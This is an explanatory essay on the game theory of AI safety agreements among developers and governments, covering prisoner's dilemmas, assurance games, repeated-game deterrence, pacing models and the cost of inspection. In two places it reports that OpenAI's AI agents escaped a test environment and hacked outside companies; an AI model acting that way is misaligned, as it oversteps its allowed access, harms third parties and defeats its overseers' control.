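# The smallest set of commitments that makes AI safety coordination stable

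## What would an AI safety agreement have to achieve?

In an AI safety agreement, organisations that build, use or test advanced artificial intelligence accept limits on their conduct on the understanding that others accept them too. These limits range from light ones, such as a duty to tell one another about accidents, to heavy ones, such as a cap on how fast anyone may build stronger systems. Companies in different countries, or the governments behind them, mostly cannot go to court over a breach as parties to an ordinary contract can, because no authority has power over all of them. So an agreement among them lasts only while each would rather keep it than break it.

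*Pacing the Frontier*, signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of the few companies able to build the most capable AI models, asked for tools to slow progress everywhere at once, because each company was under pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told reporters that week that pacing was in everyone's interest, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had already said in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but neither company offered to slow alone.

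### The parties and their stakes

Developers, the companies that train AI models, bear most of the burden of restraint. A developer that slows down loses sales and perhaps its place among the leaders, but one that hurries may release a product it does not understand. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes a hypothetical company that launches an image-recognition model before its engineers have finished evaluating it, for fear that a competitor will reach the niche first. Common restraint would let the company finish the evaluation without that fear. It would also protect the company from other developers' accidents, since one bad failure can make the public lose trust in a whole industry.

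Deployers, the organisations that put models to use, wait longer for stronger models when development slows. The delay may matter less than it seems, because Anthropic expects that existing models would bring major changes in the world even if progress stopped today, as most organisations have yet to absorb them. In return, deployers get systems that are less likely to cause unexpected harm, which also protects people and companies that don't use them. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs.

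Evaluators, the bodies that test or audit models, need restraint for their work to be useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that there is little use in learning that a system is unsafe if nobody can stop its development or release. Evaluators are vulnerable because they depend on the companies they examine for access, and sometimes for money. The American nuclear industry has a similar arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident, plant operators created and funded their own inspector, INPO, which evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry.

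Governments compete with each other over AI and also set the rules for the companies building it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe the choice governments face as a trade-off between the advantages of being first (influence over standards, new markets, military leverage) and the dangers of getting there carelessly. Money is also at stake, as Axios estimated that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market depends on AI. Governments also decide whether companies may coordinate. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law, which restricts collusion between competitors, might stop American laboratories from agreeing to a pause.

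### Why each party advances

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reduces AI safety coordination to two parties that each choose whether to hold back or advance.

| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 | A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |
| **A advances** | A gets 3.2, B gets 0.6 | A gets 1.0, B gets 1.0 |

Gan's players are two governments. The values are illustrative, not estimates, and Gan built them from assumed figures for survival, strategic control and cost. The reasoning that follows depends only on how the players rank the four outcomes, so it also applies to two companies with the same ranking.

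If B holds back, A gets 2.5 by holding back and 3.2 by advancing. If B advances, A gets 0.6 by holding back and 1.0 by advancing. A therefore does better by advancing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both advance and each gets 1.0, when each could have had 2.5 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone do not solve it, because even if A believes B's promise to hold back, A still does better by advancing.

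With these numbers, a party has two reasons to advance. One is temptation, because it gains an extra 0.7 by advancing while its rival holds back. The other is fear, because it loses 0.4 by holding back while its rival advances. The two call for different remedies, and fear can exist without temptation.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Suppose a party that advances alone gets only 2.2, perhaps because a system built in a hurry endangers its builder too. Now A's best choice depends on what B does. If B holds back, A prefers to hold back (2.5 against 2.2). If B advances, A prefers to advance (1.0 against 0.6). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what the parties expect of each other. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but leave to chase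 a hare if they doubt the others will stay.

Whether A does better by holding back depends on p, the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 2.5p + 0.6(1 − p) to A, and advancing is worth 2.2p + 1.0(1 − p), so holding back is better when p exceeds 4/7, or about 57 percent. If advancing while B holds back were worth 3.2 to A instead of 2.2, advancing would be better at every value of p, even if A were certain that B would hold back.

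The OpenAI essay lists five conditions that favour cooperation on safety, and each changes one number in this calculation. Greater trust raises p, a larger shared benefit raises the 2.5, and a larger shared disaster lowers the 1.0. Less exposure to a rival's misconduct raises the 0.6. Less advantage from one's own misconduct lowers the 3.2, and if that payoff falls below 2.5, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

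*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is an assurance game. If building such a system carries a real chance of starting a war, escaping control or upending a state's own political order, then each state would prefer that nobody built it, and would build it only if it thought the other was going to. On this view, checking can be far from perfect, because the confidence each side needs falls as racing gets worse. In the assurance version of the table, for example, lowering the payoff of a mutual race from 1.0 to 0.8 reduces the required p from 57 to 40 percent.

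Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach nearly the same conclusion from the opposite starting point. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma and lower two of its payoffs. They lower the payoff for a mutual race because of its catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone because a lead may not be decisive when rivals can steal a model or sabotage the project building it. In the resulting game, a party that races alone does exactly as well as one that joins in restraint, which puts the game on the border between those where racing alone is better and those where joint restraint is.

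*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates where the borders between these games lie. In its model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of what it builds, and the type of game depends on how bad that would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. If the two states are equally capable, the winner gains everything and there is little doubt that the technology can be built, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma as long as losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. From there up to a ratio of about 8.9 it is an assurance game, and above that each state holds back even if its rival races. If the winner's advantage is 30 percent smaller, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8. These ratios depend on each state's perceptions, which can differ. When one state is well ahead, the model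 also allows a case in which the leader prefers to pause and the laggard prefers to race.

The companies' own statements fit both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic expects that it would pause if others verifiably paused, which is the position of a player in an assurance game. But the next paragraph of the same essay describes the temptation of a prisoner's dilemma. It calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because a company that carries on while the others stop could inherit the lead.

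What an agreement has to do depends on whether the parties are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, it has to let each party see that the others are holding back, after which nobody wants to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, that information achieves nothing by itself, and the agreement has to make cheating less advantageous. When it is unclear which game applies, designing for the prisoner's dilemma seems wiser because, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) observe in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, which is an assurance game, and the reverse does not hold. However, inspections strict enough to deter cheating may expose secrets that a party would rather race than reveal, and could cause an agreement to fail where milder reassurance would have been enough.

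A worse possibility is that the parties have nothing to agree on. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players each receive 2 per round if both develop unsafely and only 1 if both develop safely. Game theorists call this a deadlock. Joint safety becomes the better outcome only once the private risk that builds up through unsafe play can exceed about 13 percent. Parties who believe the danger is below some similar threshold will not sign an agreement, and given that belief, they are right not to.

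### When an agreement enforces itself

Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when it has to survive even though any party can leave at any time, as in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025). More exactly, each party prefers to join and keep the agreement, given what the others do, with no outside enforcer. Gan's model breaks this definition into three tests.

An AI safety agreement has to leave each party better off than having no agreement. Without one, both parties race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. With one, each gets 2.5 minus whatever is lost to checking compliance. Checking can therefore reduce each party's payoff by at most 1.5 before someone refuses to sign.

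The agreement must also leave its members with no incentive to cheat. A party that has joined can still attempt a breakout, meaning that it secretly advances while the others keep the agreement. Its payoff is 3.2 if nobody finds out in time and 1.0 if somebody does and the race resumes. The chance of discovery must be high enough that the expected payoff from a breakout is no higher than the payoff from complying. The model includes no fines or courts, so the only penalty for cheating is the return of the race.

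That fear deters B only if A would actually respond. Once A has caught B, it gets 1.0 by resuming its own development and 0.6 by continuing to wait, so it would resume, and B knows this. If a race were dangerous enough, waiting could be better for A, and the threat would not be credible. Gan also runs the model with a much more dangerous scenario, in which a race that begins at the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. In that scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring deters one until about six months of safety research have made a race survivable.

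An agreement that passes all three tests can hold, but it may not come about, because mutual racing is also stable in Gan's model. Two parties who each expect the other to cheat will both advance, whatever they have signed.

### The smallest sufficient set

A commitment is an obligation that a party takes on publicly and that limits what it will do later. A set of commitments is sufficient if it makes an agreement self-enforcing. It is a smallest sufficient set if removing any one of the commitments would stop the agreement from being self-enforcing. The removal test is to drop one commitment at a time, keep the rest unchanged, and check whether joining and complying are still in each party's interest.

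Suppose that two parties with the payoffs in the table agree to pause, to admit inspectors, and to restart at once if the inspectors catch the other advancing. Without the pause, there is nothing to comply with. Without inspectors, a breakout brings 3.2 for certain, so both parties cheat. The parties can do without the promise to restart, as long as nothing else they have signed forbids a restart, because a party that catches its rival advancing would rather restart and get 1.0 than stay paused and get 0.6.

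A set of commitments is "smallest" here if it is sufficient and removing any one commitment would make it insufficient. Such a set need not be the cheapest. Permanent inspectors in every large data centre might deter a breakout by themselves, and so might a combination of satellite images, outside auditors and protection for whistleblowers, none of which would be enough alone. Both sets could meet the definition, although the first has one expensive commitment and the second has three cheaper ones. A weak commitment does not meet the definition just because it requires very little. For example, a pledge to publish a safety policy is insufficient if it leaves the payoffs unchanged.

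The same agreement can have several smallest sets of commitments. When two commitments do the same job, the test removes whichever one comes up first and then finds the other indispensable. Adding commitments can also do harm, since each one is a burden and together they may outweigh the benefits of joining. The smallest set also depends on how long the agreement is supposed to last, because compute, the stock of chips available for AI work, keeps growing during a pause and makes a breakout quicker. In Gan's example, an agreement without any promise about safety research can hold for the first year and a half, but by month 20 it needs the two sides to match each other's safety work.

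The answer also depends on what the agreement covers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety testing, information sharing and pooling resources among the things laboratories might do together. The temptation to cheat is stronger in some of these than in others. A company that hides its accidents avoids some embarrassment but does not get ahead of its competitors by doing so, and the other members can stop sending it their own reports. An agreement to share accident reports may therefore need very little to remain stable.

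A commitment to test before release is harder to keep, because a party that skips the tests can win a market. But releases are public, so the parties mainly need someone competent to confirm that the tests took place. Evaluators can fill this role, which a simple exchange of reports does not require.

Limits on speed are the hardest of these. A lead won by cheating may be permanent, and Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The company adds that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman proposed an intermediate option, shared limits on how capable AI may become, with safeguards in place before each step up. To keep to such limits, rivals would first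 have to agree on how to measure capability, which incident reports and release tests would not require.

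## When will rivals hold back without an agreement?

In the previous section's payoff table, A and B choose once. AI developers choose again with every training run and every release, and each can base its next choice on what the others did last time. A developer that advances while its rivals hold back gains now but may lose more later, when they stop holding back. Economists worked out much of this logic by studying cartels, whose members want to keep prices high but cannot ask a court to enforce the deal.

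### How the threat of a race deters cheating

Suppose that A and B face the table's choice in every period, with no known end. Each period's payoff is C = 2.5 for mutual restraint, R = 1.0 for mutual racing and T = 3.2 for a secret advance. Both hold back until someone advances and then advance forever, a rule economists call grim trigger. A breach takes L periods to discover.

The discount factor δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 that arrives one period later. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower if a party is impatient or if the dealings may end before the next period.

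A party that complies gets C in every period, which is worth C/(1 − δ) today. A party that cheats gets T for L periods and R from then on, which is worth (T(1 − δ^L) + Rδ^L)/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good as cheating if C ≥ T(1 − δ^L) + Rδ^L, which rearranges to:

δ^L ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

With these payoffs the right-hand side is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. If a breach is noticed after one period, restraint holds as long as each party values a payoff next period at 32 percent or more of its value now. If noticing takes six periods, δ has to be at least 0.83, the sixth root of 0.32. The threat to race after a breach is credible because, as in Gan's model, a party whose rival is racing prefers to race too.

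If the periods are months, a discount factor of 0.83 means that a party values a payoff a year away at about a tenth of its value today. Few companies are that impatient, so on these numbers most would be patient enough to comply. The formula is more sensitive to what happens to a cheat after discovery. If the secret advance gives the cheat a lasting lead, so that it gets 2.0 per period instead of 1.0 in the race that follows, the required discount factor rises from 0.32 to 0.58. If it gets 2.5 or more per period, no amount of patience is enough, because the cheat never ends up worse off than it would have been by complying.

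Restraint also depends on rivals not knowing when the contest will end. If both know which period is the last, neither has anything to lose by advancing in it. They therefore gain nothing by holding back in the second-to-last period, so both advance there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Developers face much the same problem if they expect one of them to build, by a foreseeable date, a system that settles the contest.

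### Too many stable outcomes

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin 2008, in work dating from 1986) shows that if two players are patient enough, any feasible outcome can be stable as long as each gets more than it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. In the table, a party can always guarantee itself 1.0 by advancing. Mutual restraint therefore qualifies, but so does an arrangement in which A always holds back and B advances in three periods out of four. A averages about 1.08 and B about 3.03, and A accepts this because a race would give it only 1.0.

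Patience makes restraint possible but does not determine which kind of restraint the parties will practise, so a party that thinks it has agreed to one kind may see the other's conduct as cheating. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI model, cooperation is stable if δ is at least 0.35. The experiment sets δ at 0.8, but the paper notes that mutual defection is an equilibrium of any repeated prisoner's dilemma.

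People in laboratory experiments respond to these thresholds, though not reliably. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They found that cooperation was more likely when it could be an equilibrium, but that this alone did not guarantee it.

Doubt about the other player is one plausible reason. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to advance in every period whatever A does. With a lag of one period, holding back is then worth trying only if δ is at least 0.42, instead of 0.32. Greater doubt raises this threshold further.

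### When a breach is hard to recognise

The calculation so far assumes that cheating is always discovered, though slowly. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose members cannot see one another's output. They see only the market price, which falls if someone has cheated but also if customers buy less. They can still deter cheating by competing hard for a set time whenever the price falls below an agreed level, then returning to restraint. In this equilibrium nobody cheats, but price wars still break out from time to time, because members would start cheating if they stopped reacting to low prices.

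A sudden jump in a rival's test scores is ambiguous in the same way, since it could come from a secret training run or a good idea. With grim trigger, the first false alarm would end restraint for good. Suppose one period in 20 brings a false alarm, and each alarm instead sets off five periods of racing. Restraint then lasts an average of 20 periods between races, and each party averages a payoff of 2.2 per period, compared with 2.5 with perfect information and 1.0 in a permanent race.

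Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti asked in 1986 what the best punishment would be. In Pearce's account, quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), reacting mildly to a wide range of suspicious signals is generally less efficient than reacting severely to only those that point most strongly to cheating, because a wide range is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. Under the best scheme, the players respond to each signal by either carrying on as before or switching to the worst equilibrium available to them.

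This means that, besides visibility, AI developers need a signal that all of them can see and an advance agreement on what separates an ordinary surprise from a breach. A developer that decides this privately may start a race that the others see as an unprovoked attack.

### Punishments that nobody wants to carry out

Permanent racing has another weakness as a threat, because it also hurts the party that did nothing wrong. If B cheats once and A finds out, both would be better off resuming cooperation than racing forever, and B can propose that. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that if the players expect to negotiate their way back to cooperation, the threat will not deter cheating. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a point where both players would prefer to switch to another part of the same plan.

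The prisoner's dilemma allows a penalty that the injured party has no reason to forgive early, in which the cheat holds back while the injured party advances. In the table, the cheat then gets 0.6 and the injured party gets 3.2, more than the 2.5 it gets from mutual restraint. If the cheat refuses to hold back, the penalty starts again. With a lag of one period, a single period of this penalty deters cheating if δ is at least 0.37, slightly more than the 0.32 that permanent racing requires. The cheat accepts the penalty because refusing brings 1.0 for one period and only postpones the return to 2.5.

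In AI, the equivalent would be for a developer caught advancing in secret to stop while the others caught up. That is less provocative than a general race, and the others would have good reason to insist on it. But it works only if they can still catch up and the cheat stops when told to. Farrell and Maskin also show that the prisoner's dilemma is a favourable case. When two firms compete on price, full collusion survives renegotiation only if each gets almost a third of the joint profit, so a lopsided deal may fail even if both firms are patient. They also doubt whether their concepts suit games with more than two players, where some players could strike a side deal.

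### A race with a safety threshold

In all these games the payoffs are the same in every period, but in an AI race capabilities and dangers build up. Even a simple build-up can change which outcome the players prefer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, joint safety is the better outcome only because risk accumulates.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose capabilities accumulate over time. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and a firm that pauses keeps what it has and can resume at any time. A safety threshold, which might stand for the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a fixed rate that is slower than racing. A disaster can happen only while the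 more advanced firm is above the threshold, and the risk stays the same or grows as that firm moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If a firm pauses above the threshold, its existing systems stay risky until the threshold catches up.

Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Its own capability has the stronger effect, so both firms' profits rise if they advance together.

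Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always move at full speed. In pacing, two tied firms race up to the threshold and then advance exactly as fast as it does. If they are somewhat above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm has fallen behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides when to slow down and let it. Pacing in this model therefore requires the leader to give up its lead, which is a serious sacrifice.

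Racing is an equilibrium when the danger is below the upper of two cutoffs, and permanent joint pacing is an equilibrium when the danger is above the lower one. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria.

Suppose, for example, that the risk is the same at every distance above the threshold, that the threshold rises at half the speed of racing, and that a firm's own progress raises its profit twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh use the last two assumptions in one of their examples. Suppose also that profits double every year if both firms race, and therefore grow by about 41 percent a year if both pace. The cutoffs are then a 29 percent and a 50 percent chance of disaster per year.

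| Yearly chance of disaster above the threshold | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 29 percent | Racing |
| 29 to 50 percent | Racing and pacing |
| Above 50 percent | Pacing |

Below 29 percent, the extra growth from racing together outweighs the danger for both firms, which is the deadlock described in the previous section. Between 29 and 50 percent, both firms would rather pace together, but a firm whose rival always races does better by racing too. A leader can slow down alone and keep the frontier at the safety threshold until its rival catches up. Above 50 percent, that period of safety is worth more to the leader than the lead it gives up, so permanent racing is no longer stable.

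These figures show how much risk two firms may accept when a disaster costs them only their own profits, but they don't estimate the real danger. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they also counted everyone else's losses.

#### Faster safety progress and patience

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because a pacing firm can then advance faster without taking risks, so it gives up less by not racing. In the example, if the threshold rose at 90 percent of racing speed instead of half, the cutoffs would fall to about 7 and 13 percent. Faster safety progress therefore makes restraint easier to sustain but does not guarantee it. If the risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close safety progress comes to the speed of racing.

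Patience also favours pacing when the danger grows as firms move further from safety, but for a different reason than in the grim trigger calculation. The worst risks of a race then lie in the future, and patient firms give them more weight. Patience does not change the cutoffs if the risk is the same at every distance from safety.

#### What retaliation adds

In the pacing pattern, firms respond only to their current positions and the current threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also ask what firms could achieve if they remembered past breaches and used grim trigger. As long as the risk never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent joint pacing is stable exactly when each firm prefers it to joint racing at every level of capability it would pass through. The discount-factor condition gives the same answer when detection is instant, because δ^L equals 1 when L is zero and the condition reduces to C ≥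 R. Two firms that detect breaches instantly therefore need only prefer joint restraint to a joint race for restraint to be stable, although they may still end up racing.

### Hidden capabilities

Developers cannot fully see each other's progress, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. The last part of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes a fixed lag before a firm's progress becomes visible to its rival and starts to affect profits and risk. Each firm paces as long as everything it can see is consistent with its rival pacing, and races otherwise.

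A cheat can now race for the length of the lag before its rival reacts. Both then move at full speed, so the cheat keeps its lead until a disaster ends the game. A longer lag gives a larger lead, so in the range where both patterns are stable, pacing survives only up to a certain lag. In the example where the threshold rises at half speed, with the discount rate Fudenberg and Koh use for it, that limit is about ten and a half months if the chance of disaster is 46 percent a year, and about six weeks if it is 34 percent.

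That discount rate is extreme. A firm using it would value a dollar of next year's profit at about 12 cents, and more patient firms could tolerate longer lags. Still, firms that are only slightly better off pacing than racing need to see each other's internal work almost as it happens. When the danger is above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing at any lag, but joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag.

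Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release. For instance, a firm could let an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, follow its research from inside. This is the clearest theoretical example of a commitment that changes the outcome without limiting anyone's speed.

The result assumes that a system poses no danger until the firm deploys it. This is doubtful, because the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs escaped from a test environment. If internal systems are dangerous too, a firm has less reason to race in secret, but if it does, its rivals also bear a risk they cannot see.

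### What the model leaves out

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know exactly where the safety threshold is. Real developers disagree about how safe their systems are, so a developer that sincerely believes it is pacing at the threshold may look to its rival as if it is racing past it. Under grim trigger, that misunderstanding would start the same race as deliberate cheating. To avoid this, developers would need a common way to measure capability and safety, and a common list of what counts as speeding up. They would have to decide, for example, whether a company that stops training larger models but uses its existing ones to automate its research is still holding back.

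The model also assumes that the threshold rises by itself. In reality, developers do much of the safety research, and a firm could slow it down by moving staff to other work. The model has only two firms, and a third that cared less about disaster could undo their restraint. The race also has no finish line, so no firm can win outright and become immune to retaliation. If one could, pacing would be harder to sustain, for the same reason that a lasting lead raised the required patience in the grim trigger calculation.

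A disaster would harm both firms equally, so a leader has a reason to slow down even for a rival it distrusts. The argument depends on this shared interest, which would be weaker if an accident ruined only the company responsible or if the public blamed a single developer.

### Getting from racing to pacing

When both patterns are stable, a firm that is already racing has no reason to slow down alone if it is sure its rival will keep racing, even if the loss from trying is small compared with the possible gain. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had never slowed, if the rival then keeps racing. Two tied firms that paced together would each be 16 percent better off than in a race.

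*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, examines stopping more closely. It begins with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." In the paper's model, a firm that stops cannot start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. Once the danger is high enough, each firm wants everyone to stop but would rather stop second. If the delay is long, both can go on racing until disaster strikes. If it is short enough, then under a mild condition on payoffs both stop in finite time, but they overshoot by an amount that shrinks as the delay gets shorter.

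The outcome also depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival would not stop under any circumstances. If both think this likely, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. If both think it very unlikely, they almost certainly stop. In between, either can happen, and faster detection can do harm. Each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so it is tempted to let a joint stopping date pass. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still, because the rival will soon see the stop and follow.

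The two papers differ in whether a firm can resume after it stops. A firm that stops permanently risks its future on the rival's response, but it loses little from a short, reversible pause if the rival ignores it. Small, visible and reversible steps therefore look like a less risky way to build confidence than one large step.

Talking beforehand may help as well. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derived a separate critical discount factor for players who can communicate before they choose, and found that it helped predict cooperation in laboratory experiments. Players in a laboratory have much less to hide than AI developers, so communication may have a weaker effect between companies.

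Pausing gets harder the longer rivals race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two tied firms that are only a little above the safety threshold will pause until safety catches up. Beyond a certain distance above it, they keep racing, because they would lose too much growth while waiting and would be in danger the whole time. Firms that keep racing while they look for reasons to trust each other may therefore reach a point where neither will pause, though both once would have.

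## How much checking does an agreement need?

An agreement needs enough checking that breaking out isn't worth the risk, but not so much that one side refuses to sign. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out when such a level of checking exists.

### Where the payoffs come from

To build the payoff table, Gan values survival at 1 and full strategic control, the dominant position that goes to whoever leads in AI, at a further 4. Rivals who both pause or both race can each expect half of that control. A party that advances alone takes all of it. A catastrophe would wipe out the value of both survival and control. Its probability is 10 percent if nobody advances, 20 percent if one side does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. This gives:

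- Both hold back: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- One side advances alone: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Both advance: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- One side holds back alone: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Of the 1.5 that each side gains by cooperating, lower risk supplies 0.9 and saved development costs supply 0.6.

The same factors explain why a party would resume development after catching its rival. Restarting recovers half of strategic control, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. Subtracting 0.6 for added development costs and 0.2 for the fall in the chance of survival from 80 to 60 percent leaves restarting 0.4 better than waiting. If survival were worth 3 instead of 1, the gains and losses would be equal, and the threat to restart would not be credible. A government that cares much more about survival than about control is therefore worse at deterring a breakout,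 because its rival knows that it would rather wait than join a dangerous race.

### What deterrence costs

Before the pause starts, the two sides agree on a monitoring intensity, m, which is the average number of times per month that inspectors would find evidence of a secret programme if one existed. Each side pays 27 × m up front. A breakout brings the cheating side 1.0 if inspectors find it within the response window of w months, and 3.2 otherwise.

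The chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). A breakout does not pay if

(1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 + e^(−mw) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. With a window of 12 months, m has to be at least 0.383/12, or about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, and their chance of finding it within the window is only 32 percent. This is enough because a cheat loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it in time and gains only 0.7 if they do not. The 32 percent is the same ratio, 0.7/2.2, that set the required patience in the repeated game.

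Neither side will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Deterrence requires an m of only 0.032, so an agreement is possible. At that level, monitoring lowers each side's payoff by 0.86, leaving 1.64, compared with 1.0 from racing. In general, a voluntary agreement is possible when the monitoring needed for deterrence lowers each side's payoff by no more than that side gains from cooperating. If the sides differ, the one that is harder to deter sets the minimum m, and the one less willing to accept monitoring sets the maximum.

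Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even after both sides have paid for inspectors. The minimum monitoring needed for deterrence also does little to stop a party that attempts a breakout anyway, because the attempt succeeds 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take a detection rate of 0.19 a month and cost each side 5.2, more than three times the 1.5 it gains by cooperating. Even if each side spent that entire gain on monitoring, inspectors would have only a 49 percent chance of finding a breakout within 12 months. Parties that want to be nearly certain of catching a breakout therefore need much cheaper monitoring.

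### Why the response window shrinks

How long the leader has to respond depends on how quickly its rival, the follower, could catch up during the pause. Gan assumes the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion slows as the gap closes because there is less left to learn, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would need only six. The leader can therefore gain time by protecting its research. In the model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as restrictions on chips might do, lengthens it to 13.3.

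The follower's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so the later it cheats, the less time it needs to catch up. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
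| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both sides would refuse the monitoring that deterrence requires. The limit is a window of 6.9 months (0.383/0.0556), which the follower's catch-up time reaches at month 18.9. The capability gap that both governments can see has not changed by then, so they can learn little from it about how much time they have to respond.

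| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

When monitoring is cheap, the limit comes from the 36-month length of the pause. A follower that cheated after month 31.8 would not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

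Matched safety research helps because it reduces risk only while the agreement holds. The obligation lapses after a breakout, so a side that cheats loses the benefit. If the follower does as much safety research as the leader, Gan estimates that the risk of catastrophe under the agreement falls by about a third. Complying is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, so each side is less tempted to cheat and will spend more on monitoring. The extra months disappear if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

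Closely matched rivals have less time to detect cheating. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Neither side would pay for that much monitoring at the original price, but half that price would be low enough. If the rivals are also equally capable, a breakout puts the cheater ahead at once, so cooperation depends on how large a lead would be decisive. Cooperation is supportable until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, but never if it takes only six. Leading companies in the same country are probably closer to this case than to Gan's leader and follower, so an agreement between them may need faster detection than one between governments.

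### How far to trust the dates

The dates are sensitive to the assumed values of survival and control. If control were worth 5 instead of 4, the shortest workable window would rise from 6.9 to 8.1 months, and the agreement would fail at about month 14.

The level of danger matters even more. In Gan's much more dangerous scenario, where no amount of monitoring deters a breakout for the first six months, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. When a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat to restart it is credible immediately, but each side gains so little from cooperating that the agreement can be sustained only until month 0.1. In this model, an agreement is easiest to keep when the danger is serious but not so extreme that neither side would resume the race.

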